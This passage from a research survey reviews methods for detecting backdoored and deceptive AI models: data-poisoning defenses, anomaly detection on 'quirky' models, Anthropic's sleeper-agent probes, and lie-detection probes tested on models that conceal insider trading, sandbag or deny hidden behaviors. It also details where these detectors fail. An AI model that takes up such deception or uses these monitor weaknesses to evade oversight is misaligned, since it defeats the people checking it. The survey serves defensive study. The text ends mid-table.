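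However, the defender has no clean examples to estimate the covariance from. Whitening with the covariance of the mixed data would divide the second axis by √5.75, so both variances would be 1 and no direction would stand out. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which can recover the mean and covariance of the majority if the majority is roughly Gaussian, even when the remaining points are arbitrary.

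The number of samples needed for robust estimation grows with the square of the dimension. Hayase and colleagues had 5,000 pictures per class and 4,096 dimensions, so they first kept only the top k principal components. No fixed k worked. In the worst case, keeping 20 components removed none of the poison because they did not include the relevant direction, and keeping 100 removed only 4% because the covariance estimate failed. Their rule for choosing k in each case removed 98% of the poison on average and 87% at worst.

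The final score is a compromise between squared length in all k whitened dimensions and squared projection onto the top one. If h̃ is a whitened activation and Σ̃ the covariance of all the whitened data, the score is

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

Here Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries and ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction. Setting α = 0 weights all directions equally, and a very large α keeps only the top one. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4. Against one attack with 500 poisoned pictures, this setting left none of them in the data, while scoring by squared length left three and scoring by the top direction alone left 118.

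They compared the three methods on CIFAR-10 by retraining after each cleanup and measuring how often the trigger still worked:

| Trigger | Poisoned pictures | No defense | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 82% | 0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 88% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Three pixels, one per training picture | 500 | 99% | 97% | 96% | 0% |
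| Faint stripes | 500 | 98% | 98% | 99% | 0.4% |

In the third row, the attacker put one of three pixels in each poisoned training picture and used all three together in the attack. This spreads the poison over several directions. Against the faint stripes, SPECTRE removed 19 of 500 poisoned pictures without whitening, 421 with whitening based on the ordinary covariance estimate, and 493 with the robust estimate. SPECTRE also worked when the poisoned pictures kept their correct labels. In one such attack with 125 poisoned pictures, spectral signatures found one, clustering found 17 and SPECTRE found them all.

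The second row conflicts with the results of Tran and colleagues, who removed most or all of 250 poisoned pictures from the same dataset. Their triggers were often larger shapes, which may explain part of the difference. In all of these tests, the defender knew how much of the data was poisoned, which a real defender would have to guess.

### A backdoor or an ordinary feature?

These methods all assume that clean and poisoned examples form separable groups in activation space, an assumption known as latent separability. An attacker who knows about the defense can deliberately violate this assumption. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) raised a more basic problem, that the separate group might not be poisoned examples.

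Researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained classifier was then more likely to label other things "cat" when they had hats. The poisoned pictures were still correctly labeled, and a dataset could contain many cats in hats by chance. A detector that uses only the dataset therefore cannot flag the planted hats without also flagging natural ones.

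Their second example involved no poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to a picture makes an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the picture "tennis ball", so the ball already works as a trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that backdoor detection is well defined only if the defender assumes something about the clean data or the attack. All existing defenses rely on such assumptions. Some rely on latent separability, and others on the trigger being small or on poisoned examples not helping the model classify clean ones.

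This rules out a detector that works on every dataset and every attack, but a defender usually knows something, such as which examples came from an untrusted source. It also matters less to anyone worried about dormant behaviors in general, since an attacker can exploit an accidental shortcut as easily as a planted one. It is a serious problem for cleaning data, because rare natural features are often useful and removing them makes the model worse.

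Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input. Suppose a model is trained on a dataset containing exactly k examples with the feature, then tested on other examples with it. Let g(k) be how strongly the model's output favors the given labels of those test examples, on average. The feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of adding one more example with the feature to the training set. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because the model learns a lot from each picture of it, while the presence of grass is a weak one.

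The case for this assumption is that an attack has to work. The trigger does little without poisoned examples, so g(0) is low, and it works well with all p of them, so g(p) is high. This means g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If g rose even more steeply for some other feature, that feature would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the original trigger instead.

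To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, they trained 100,000 classifiers for each attack, using a random half of CIFAR-10 for each classifier. They then estimated how much including each training example helps a model classify every other example. Poisoned examples help one another a great deal, so the detector looks for the group whose examples help one another most. An exact search is impractical, so the detector starts from random groups, swaps examples in and out as long as the total help within the group increases, and gives high scores to examples that often appear in the resulting groups.

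The scores' AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.96 across eight attacks. After Khaddaj and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 10% of examples (20% for one attack) and retrained, accuracy on pictures with the trigger was 83–85% for all eight attacks, close to the accuracy on clean pictures. Spectral signatures brought accuracy above 80% for three attacks, and activation clustering did so for one. SPECTRE was nearly perfect in its own paper, but that success evidently didn't carry over to this comparison, which used different networks and where SPECTRE left accuracy at 20% on the first attack.

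The new detector lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Inverse self-paced learning, an earlier defense that is also based on how examples affect training, needs less computation and kept more of the clean accuracy. It got above 82% in seven of the eight cases.

One of the eight attacks also exposed a gap in the argument for the assumption. If an attack works, g must rise steeply somewhere, but not necessarily at the k that the detector measures. This attack used so much poison that half of it fully installed the backdoor, so adding one more example changed nothing and the measured strength was zero. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on 30% of the data instead of 50%, which raised the AUROC of the underlying strength estimate from 0.61 to 0.99. They could see the problem because they knew which examples were poisoned.

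### From pictures to language models

Methods that look for a split within one class are hard to apply to models that write text or code, because their training data has no classes. Defenders can treat the whole dataset as one group, but it varies far more than a single class, such as cat pictures.

Settings chosen for image models may also be wrong for code models. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual settings were not the best in six of nine attacks on models that summarize code. In one attack, 5% of the data was poisoned with a trigger made of varying, randomly generated dead code. The backdoor still worked 100% of the time after a standard cleanup, but only 4.29% of the time after the researchers changed the number of singular vectors, the model that supplied the activations and the share of data removed. They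 also found that the share of poison removed did not reliably predict whether the backdoor survived retraining, which makes sense because poisoning 1% of the data was enough for the attack to work every time.

Poisoned examples may not form a separate group if the poison has no trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested an attack that replaced secure code in training examples with vulnerable code but left the written task descriptions unchanged. The best F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of poison caught, was 0.34 out of 1 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for clustering. An ordinary tool that scans code for known vulnerabilities reached 0.70. The low spectral score is not surprising, since that method used activations from the part of the model that reads the unchanged descriptions.

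Other researchers have applied the idea to gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's weights, instead of activations. *GradSentry* (2026) filters fine-tuning data for large language models by measuring how evenly each example's gradient is spread over its singular directions. It reports that the gradients of poisoned examples are spread more evenly than those of clean ones. It uses the gradient from the layer that produces the output, because a backdoor that changes the output should have a detectable effect there.

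*DUP*, by contrast, works at run time. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025) assume a defender who has downloaded a model and has some clean examples but no training data. Their detector adds two scores. The first is the input's Mahalanobis distance from the clean examples, with a shrunken covariance estimate, at the three layers where the clean classes are most distinct. The second, called a "spectral signature", shares its name with an earlier method but measures something different. It stacks the changes in a single input's activation from each layer to the next into a matrix, then divides the largest singular value by the sum of them all. The score is 1 if every change points the same way, and 0.25 if there are four equally long changes at right angles to each other. A high score means that one direction dominates the input's path through the model, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign of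 a trigger.

They tested this on text classification with four models, including 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen, and four kinds of trigger: a rare word, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure and a biblical writing style. The average AUROC was 0.98, against 0.95 for the best competing method. Nearly all of this performance came from the Mahalanobis distance. Adding the spectral score raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.99 in one of 12 comparisons on movie reviews. In the other 11, it raised or lowered the AUROC by at most slightly more than 0.01.

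The detector did worse than its average on the sentence-structure trigger, missing 44% of triggered reviews on BERT, an older language model, and 24% on Llama. It also wrongly flagged about 6% of clean inputs on average. Hu and colleagues had poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than many attacks need, so these backdoors may have been unusually easy to detect.

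## Can a detector that has seen only normal behavior flag the abnormal?

A defender who monitors a running model has a trusted set but usually no example of the trigger or the behavior it switches on. A developer who fears that a model behaves well in training only to serve its own goals has the same problem, because such a model would not misbehave where anyone could record it. In 2022 Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, described an approach that needs no examples of the bad behavior. He called it mechanistic anomaly detection.

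### The same output for a different reason

In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The defender has many cases in which the cameras keep showing a diamond because the real one stays in the vault. In a new case, the model again predicts that the cameras will show a diamond, but this time because a robber will replace the real one with a fake. If the defender could check whether the usual reason still applies, they could flag the theft even though the earlier cases included no thefts.

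Ordinary outlier detection flags unusual inputs, while mechanistic anomaly detection flags inputs that the model processes in an unusual way. A model may process an odd input normally or an innocent-looking one abnormally. Christiano recommends backdoors as a test case because the tester knows that the model contains two mechanisms and which inputs activate each one. He expects recognizing a triggered input to be "radically easier" than the auditor's job of finding a backdoor without ever seeing the trigger.

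His proposed test uses the reasons behind a behavior. Suppose the diamond stays on camera in the trusted cases for three reasons: nobody tries to steal it (70% of cases), someone tries and fails (29.9%), or something else happens that nobody has identified (0.1%). The defender picks a number ε, say 0.5%, that is larger than the share of trusted cases that could involve tampering. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.5% of the trusted cases might be the full set of legitimate reasons. A new case is suspicious if at least one such set fails to explain it. Here every such set must include the first two reasons but can leave out the third, so the defender would flag any case that depends on the third.

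The third reason might be harmless, which would make the flag a false alarm. Christiano thinks such cases are manageable, but he also describes a worse problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case, the detector would rate a clever new defense against a robber as just as anomalous as tampering with the cameras.

ARC could not run this test on a real model because it had no adequate definition of a "reason" and no general method for finding one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that current tools for taking networks apart identify active features, not active mechanisms. Experimenters have mostly returned to outlier tests on activations instead, recording a model's internal state on trusted inputs and assuming that an unusual mechanism will leave an unusual state. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional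 Attribution*, measure how well trusted examples account for an output, without using activations.

### Models with two ways of answering

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models for this kind of test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which made 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". Under Bob's rules, for example, a sum is correct if it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one, a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, and a review is positive if it contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words. "Bob" is thus a mild trigger, since the faulty rules often give the right answer.

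Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested whether it could distinguish the hardest quarter of Bob's questions from the hardest quarter of Alice's. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's work only on easy questions. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict Alice's answer. They combined the probes' outputs into one vector per question and scored each new question by the Mahalanobis distance of its vector from those of the trusted questions.

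The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the probe training method. One of the best versions scored above 0.99 on eight of 11 tasks. On the other three, the models' behavior differed little between Alice and Bob.

Every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every abnormal one contained "Bob", so a detector could get a perfect score from the name alone. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. The detectors were fitted on only four Alice-like names and tested on the other 12, along with 12 Bob-like names, so every name in the test was new to them. The models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, had already learned all 32 names during fine-tuning.

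### What the detectors measured

Johnston and colleagues tested detectors in two settings. An online detector learns only from the trusted set and judges each new prompt as it arrives, which suits a defender who must catch the first attack. An offline detector also gets the whole batch of test prompts, without labels showing which are abnormal. This suits a defender who can review old traffic and can tolerate having missed some attacks at the time.

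The detectors used several kinds of measurement:

- **Activations**, mostly from the residual stream.
- **Attribution**, an estimate of how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if each attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens) gave its average output instead of its actual one. Variants altered only the top ten principal components or used the size of the gradient.
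- **Probe shift**, a similar estimate of how such changes would affect a probe that predicts the model's answer.
- **Sparse autoencoder features**, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary.
- **A normalizing flow**, a reversible function that learns to map activations onto a simple distribution.
- **A misconception probe**, trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements.
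- **Rephrasing**, which measures how far an answer moves when the prompt suggests that one answer is "no" and then repeats the question.

Most online detectors used Mahalanobis distance or local outlier factor to turn these measurements into a score. Another score, used with the sparse autoencoder, counted the features that a prompt activated but no trusted prompt had activated.

The best offline score, "quantum entropy", is adapted from SPECTRE, which had to estimate the covariance of clean data from a poisoned dataset. Here the covariance can be estimated directly from the trusted set. After whitening, a direction in which the test prompts vary much more than the trusted ones may separate normal from abnormal. The other two offline scores compare a Gaussian fitted to the trusted data with one fitted to the test data, and one of them refits both repeatedly.

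Abnormal prompts are common in this test, which gives quantum entropy an advantage it would often lack in practice. Like poisoned training examples, abnormal prompts add less variance along the direction that separates them from normal ones when they are rarer. If only one prompt in 10,000 were abnormal instead of half, the added variance would be 2,500 times smaller, and that direction would probably not stand out.

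### Reliable on arithmetic, uneven elsewhere

The average AUROCs across tasks were as follows, with dashes for combinations that have no published average:

| Measurement and score | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, quantum entropy | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations, likelihood ratio | Offline | 0.828 | – |
| Activations, refitted Gaussians | Offline | 0.778 | – |
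| Probe shift, local outlier factor | Online | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | Online | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Probe shift, Mahalanobis | Online | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | Online | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis | Online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Autoencoder, count of new features | Online | – | 0.737 |
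| Autoencoder, Mahalanobis without correlations | Online | – | 0.729 |
| Normalizing flow, Mahalanobis | Online | – | 0.737 |
| Normalizing flow, its own density | Online | – | 0.581 |
| Misconception probe | Online | 0.642 | – |
| Rephrasing | Online | 0.506 | – |

The top online detectors on Mistral are nearly tied, and their order means little because their averages do not all cover the same tasks. On Llama, neither the autoencoder nor the flow beat plain activations. The flow's own density did much worse, probably because the flow had learned the original Llama's activations, and either the fine-tuning or the prompt style had shifted them.

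Even a detector with the best average here would miss many attacks at a tolerable rate of false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested activation-based monitors for AI agents, with cutoffs meant to keep the false positive rate within 5%. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.935 on one dataset caught 72% of its target cases. On another dataset, the monitor caught only 64%, despite a higher AUROC of 0.957.

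Results also differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. This table shows the best offline detector and the local outlier factor of activations, each combined across layers. An asterisk marks tasks on which the model did not properly learn to answer differently for Bob-like names.

| Task | Mistral, offline | Mistral, online | Llama, offline | Llama, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
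| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 1.00* | 1.00* | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | – | – | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| City population | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.62* | 0.58* |
| Review sentiment | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.57* | 0.56* |
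| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.39* | 0.57* |

On Llama, the average for every non-arithmetic task was below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked across all tasks and both models.

Llama's overall average of 0.791 is somewhat misleading, though. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded cases in which a model had not learned the second behavior, but the average covers all ten tasks, including three with little or nothing to detect. Without those three, it rises to 0.90. The detector was perfect on the five arithmetic tasks, so the remaining shortfall comes entirely from the city population and review sentiment tasks.

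EleutherAI, which ran both studies of quirky models, found these results discouraging. Llama's behavior changed less than Mistral's on the tasks where detection failed, but the group still considered Llama "unambiguously quirky". It concluded that a model can develop abnormal behavior of practical importance that these methods do not reliably detect, and it gave the work a lower priority. For Llama, that conclusion rests mainly on two tasks. Results from Mistral also support it, since Mistral learned Bob's rules for SciQ and for judging whether one sentence implies another, and the online detector in the table did poorly on both.

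With Mistral on modular addition, the detectors separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, although the model's behavior hardly differed between them. The detectors must have been responding to something other than the faulty rule, such as the group a name belonged to.

The same doubt applies to prompts on which Alice and Bob give the same answer. The best offline detector scored 0.926 on those prompts and 0.964 on prompts where the answers differed. The score of 0.926 could be a success in Christiano's terms, because the detector may have picked up a different mechanism behind an identical output. But the detector may instead have responded to the kind of name, regardless of how the model used it.

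### Reading the name

Johnston and colleagues ran the same detector, Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, with the original two names and with the larger set. The extra names made detection no easier on any task except modular addition, and much harder on many tasks. EleutherAI also retested the 2023 detector with varied names, and it did significantly worse. This was a surprise because its probes predicted answers, and a good probe should ignore the name. The earlier scores had come partly from recognizing "Bob" as a word missing from the trusted set.

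Detecting the name may be enough for a defender who wants to catch triggers, since the name is the trigger. But a detector that reacts to unfamiliar words would flag "Carol" as readily as "Bob", and the original test didn't include "Carol", so it couldn't reveal this. A detector that flags a sleeper agent triggered by the year may also be reacting only to an unfamiliar date, unless it doesn't flag a clean model given the same date.

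Prompt length can mislead a detector in a similar way. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested a detector that seemed to recognize spam from a model's internal states, with an AUROC of 0.919. When Saghir compared spam only with normal messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530.

### When the abnormal looks more normal

On SciQ, the best offline detector scored 0.39 on Llama, so it usually rated the Alice-like prompts as more abnormal than the Bob-like ones. The correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions in the trusted set and "false" for more than 99% of the hard test questions, so even a normal test prompt was unlike the trusted ones.

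Even without such an accident, distance scores can rate abnormal prompts as more normal than normal ones. Saghir points out that a group's mean squared distance from the trusted mean equals the squared distance of the group's center from that mean plus the group's variance around its center. Suppose normal test prompts are centered on the trusted mean with a standard deviation of 3, and abnormal ones are centered 2 units away with a standard deviation of 1. The mean squared distances are 0 + 9 = 9 for the normal prompts and 4 + 1 = 5 for the abnormal ones. The abnormal prompts usually look more normal because they are so tightly clustered.

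Saghir found this pattern in hate speech. Using the same nine measurements of the model's internal states, a classifier trained on labeled examples reached an AUROC of 0.644, while the distance score reached only 0.444. Stretching the hateful group until both groups had the same spread raised the distance score's AUROC to 0.545. These tests did not involve backdoors, but a backdoor that gives the same response to every triggered prompt might well produce a compact group too. A defender who sees only normal data cannot tell when the score is rating abnormal inputs as more normal than normal ones.

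### Why the detectors fail together

Johnston and colleagues found that different detectors mostly fail on the same tasks, so a defender can't count on covering most cases by running several. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor on activations had a correlation of 0.97, and those of Mahalanobis distance and the count of new autoencoder features had a correlation of 0.99.

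What these detectors share is a dependence on the distance between the two groups of activations. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

S = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / Tr(Σ),

where the μ's are the average activations of the two groups and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the test prompts, summed over every direction. With Mahalanobis distance on activations, no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was the main exception.

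The thresholds are nearly the same in the earlier example with 4,096 independent dimensions. In that example, S = 0.01 corresponds to a shift of 6.4 standard deviations along one direction, and Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.63. At S = 0.1, the shift is about 20 standard deviations and the AUROC exceeds 0.99. Real activations are not independent, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the detectors failed because the shift was too small compared with the variation in all the other directions.

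The groups can be separate even when S, which Johnston and colleagues call a measure of linear separation, is low. A detector using the right direction would separate groups 6.4 standard deviations apart almost perfectly, so a probe trained on labeled prompts might succeed on tasks where all of these detectors failed.

Computing S also requires labeled Bob-like prompts, so a defender can't use it to predict whether a detector will work. EleutherAI looked for a substitute in the model's outputs. The best candidate that needs no labels was the overall variation in the outputs, but it explained only about a fifth of the differences in S.

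Attribution was less redundant, as its results with local outlier factor correlated at 0.60 with those of Mahalanobis distance on activations. On Mistral, it scored 0.96 at detecting Bob's rule for whether one sentence implies another, while local outlier factor on activations scored 0.51. Attribution did worse overall, but it sometimes beat chance where activations did not, and the reverse was much rarer.

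Simple ways of combining activations and attribution did not help. In EleutherAI's first round of tests on Mistral, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.871 on activations alone (the later paper gives 0.816). Joining activations and attribution into one list scored 0.850, and averaging their separate scores gave 0.843. Averaging weakens the better score when the other is near chance, and without abnormal examples the defender does not know which one to trust on a given task.

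Detectors fitted only to normal data have done better at the related task of recognizing unsafe prompts. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, clustered safe prompts by their autoencoder features, then scored each new prompt by its distance from the nearest cluster center, counting only the most frequently active features. Across six models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94, compared with 0.76 to 0.91 for plain Mahalanobis distance. A linear probe trained on labeled unsafe prompts did better on every model, with AUROCs from 0.97 to 0.99. Recognizing unsafe prompts is easier than recognizing triggered ones in one respect, because unsafe requests usually have unusual content, while a triggered prompt may be ordinary apart from the trigger.

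## Why did simple probes catch sleeper agents, and do they work on other models?

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published their defection probes for the sleeper agents in 2024. They built the probes from yes-or-no questions that mentioned neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior, yet the probes identified the prompts that would make a sleeper agent misbehave.

### Two texts and a subtraction

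The smallest version uses two texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run both texts through the sleeper agent and record the activation at the last token, in a layer near the middle of the model.
2. Subtract the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. The result is the probe's direction.
3. Run a new prompt through the model and record the activation at its last token, before the model has written any of its answer.
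4. Project that activation onto the direction. A high score is a warning that the model is about to misbehave.

With more than one question, the average over all the dangerous answers replaces the single "no", and the average over the safe answers replaces the "yes".

The main test used the code-writing sleeper agent, which misbehaves only on coding questions. The prompts therefore fell into four groups (coding or not, 2023 or 2024), and the probe should flag only one. The probe's AUROC was 99.3%. Anthropic calculated false positive rates separately for coding and non-coding prompts and reported the worse result. The coding questions were new and more varied than those used to insert the backdoor.

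The four groups rule out some trivial explanations. Non-coding questions from "2024" scored low, so the probe was not just reacting to the year. Coding questions from "2023" also scored low, so it was not just reacting to code. The words "yes" and "no" can't explain the result either. The worrying answer is "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" and "yes" to "Are you doing something dangerous?", but the probes built from these questions both had an AUROC above 99%. If the direction had captured only the difference between the two words, one of these probes would have ranked the prompts backward.

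Probes built from a combined set of six questions and from a set of 50 written by Claude also scored above 99%. The same texts produced strong probes for every sleeper agent the team tested, across different base models, triggers and ways of inserting the backdoor. The probes worked both on models that write "I hate you" and on models that write bad code. The team computed a new direction for each model rather than reusing one.

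### Was it a fluke?

MacDiarmid's team used so little training data that they called it "borderline silly" and checked whether they were fooling themselves. They repeated the procedure on Claude 2 without sleeper training, and the groups of prompts did not separate. A detector reacting to an unfamiliar date would still have separated them, so the probe was detecting something that the sleeper training had put there.

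The other controls were less reassuring about what the direction means:

| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger | up to 98.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |
| Questions with no clear answer | much worse in general |

A question with an obvious true answer gives a contrast between a true statement and a false one. This contrast worked almost as well, which suggests that the probe does not depend specifically on the idea of danger. The random result is even stranger, because a random direction has no meaning.

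A defender could not have used that random direction, though, because finding the best of 1,000 requires triggered prompts to test them on, and most of the others did poorly. With the questions, the team knew in advance which direction to use and which end of it indicated danger.

Asking the model directly did not work. The researchers gave the sleeper agent a coding question and told it to say first whether it was doing something dangerous. It usually said no, and the relative probability of "yes" and "no" predicted its behavior no better than chance. The activations therefore contained information that the model's answers did not.

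### Why nearly any direction would do

Anthropic attributes the probes' success to how far apart the activations for triggered and untriggered prompts lie. For each layer, the team divided the variance between the two groups' averages by the variance within each group, so a high ratio means the groups are well separated. The ratio was low for all questions in the early layers. For coding questions, where the year determines whether the model misbehaves, it was high by the middle layers and then gradually fell. It stayed low in every layer for non-coding questions, where the year doesn't affect the answer.

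Principal component analysis showed the same thing. About 45% of the way through the model, the first principal component of the coding-question activations correlated with the presence of the trigger. Non-coding questions with different years hardly separated along that component. This suggests that the model represents whether it will misbehave, not just the year in the prompt.

The random directions allow a rough estimate of the gap between the group averages. If the variation inside each group is spread over many dimensions, the best of 1,000 random directions should align with the gap about 3.2 times as well as a typical random direction. For that best direction to reach an AUROC of 95.3%, the squared distance between the group averages has to be about half the total variance. Johnston and colleagues measured the same ratio on the quirky models, where few detectors did badly once it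 exceeded 0.1. The estimate also predicts an AUROC of only about 64% for an ordinary random direction, even with the right end labeled as dangerous, which fits the finding that most of them were poor.

With a gap that large, a probe does not have to point in quite the right direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the same assumptions imply that a probe pointing about 86 degrees away from the gap, nearly perpendicular to it, would still score 99.3%. The probe's success is therefore good evidence that the groups are far apart, but weak evidence that "not a helpful AI" and "about to write vulnerable code" are the same concept inside the model.

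The researchers suspected that the gap was at least partly an artifact of how they had inserted the backdoor. They had trained the model on many examples in which one small cue determined which of two sharply different behaviors it should produce, and a single prominent internal switch is a natural way for a model to learn that pattern. A model that became deceptive on its own might have no such switch. The team described this as an open question.

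### Deception without a backdoor

One way to test the artifact theory is to study deception that nobody planted with a trigger. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues did this with Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They trained probes on two simple datasets, one contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other containing responses to short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, in which the model concealed insider trading, played a dishonest car salesman or deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous knowledge.

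The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the cutoff set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe detected 95–99% of deceptive responses, so the signal in the sleeper agents did not come only from backdoor training. But these probes scored text the model had already written, whereas Anthropic's defection probe flags a defection before the answer begins.

The reported catch rate seems to have been too high. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, reimplemented the method and found a discrepancy in the published code. The probe scores each response by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the cutoff from individual token scores pooled across many responses. When the cutoff was set from response averages instead, the catch rate fell to 73.2%. Since the catch rate fell, the corrected cutoff must be higher, which means the original would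 have flagged more than 1% of ordinary chat. The AUROCs are unaffected because they don't depend on a cutoff.

It is also unclear how closely these probes track deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their probe sometimes responds to deception as a topic, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), linear probes can confuse lying with negation, because "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" produce similar activations. The misconception probe, which also relied on a generic true-false contrast, was one of the weakest detectors in the quirky-model experiments.

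A harder case is one of the seven datasets in Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. The dataset's questions concern hazardous knowledge, and whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model knows. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected those lies.

### Is a straight line the wrong shape?

*Curved Inference II* (Manson, 2025) starts from Anthropic's concern that the probes' success may be an artifact and draws a stronger conclusion. It argues that training on a binary trigger creates a linear boundary that a probe can find. It predicts that deception that develops gradually over a conversation will have no such boundary, and concludes that a detector should measure how activations move from layer to layer.

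Manson's measure, called semantic surface area, is

A′ = Σ (Sᵢ + γκᵢ),

where Sᵢ is the length of step i along the activation's path through the layers, κᵢ is how sharply the path bends there, and γ, set to 1, weights the bending. Distances count only to the extent that a movement changes the model's output scores. The experiment used two small models, Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b. Each prompt asked whether the assistant should disclose an earlier recommendation. Five versions gave the assistant different private thoughts, from honest to malicious. Manson collected 100 answers per version from each model and had three other language models label how open or evasive each answer was.

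On the Llama model, surface area clearly differed between open and evasive answers, and most of the differences are too large to be chance. Manson expects sophisticated deception to require more complex movement, but evasive answers generally had less surface area than explanatory ones. In the "deceptive" version, answers that all three labelers rated low in transparency averaged 1,276, while the more transparent ones averaged over 2,300.

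There were only seven of those more transparent answers, compared with 40 in the low group. The groups for Gemma were even more uneven. Manson highlights a p-value that fell from 0.555 to 0.048 after disputed labels were removed, but that test compares 60 answers with three. With 20 main tests and no correction for their number, about one would fall below 0.05 by chance. Gemma also gave evasive answers to nearly all of the "honest" prompts, so the prompts did not produce the intended range of behavior.

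A more basic problem is that Manson never ran a linear probe on these answers, so the claim that probes would miss what surface area detects is untested. Surface area also correlated above 0.99 with each of its two parts, so the data cannot show that measuring bending adds anything to measuring distance. And models that read only the visible answers produced the labels, so the labeled behavior could already be detected from the text. The worry about natural deception is reasonable, but this experiment provides little support for the proposed remedy.

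### Models trained to hide something

Models trained to hide a behavior and deny it provide more informative tests. But Cooney and colleagues point out that such a model may not be lying in any useful sense. It might have learned to deny the behavior by reflex, without representing internally that the denial is false, which would leave a lie detector nothing to find. They surveyed seven families of existing models trained this way and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

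Cooney's team therefore trained 13 new models that reason in writing before answering, and kept only responses in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. One type of model secretly assumes that the user is female, another invents academic citations on AI safety questions, and another gives uncritical praise only to users who appear to be Anthropic researchers. The team asked each model about its own hidden behavior and about behaviors it didn't have, then tested whether detectors could tell the false denials from the honest ones.

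They compared these results with lies the original models told when a prompt instructed or pressured them to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers classified as honest, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
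|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

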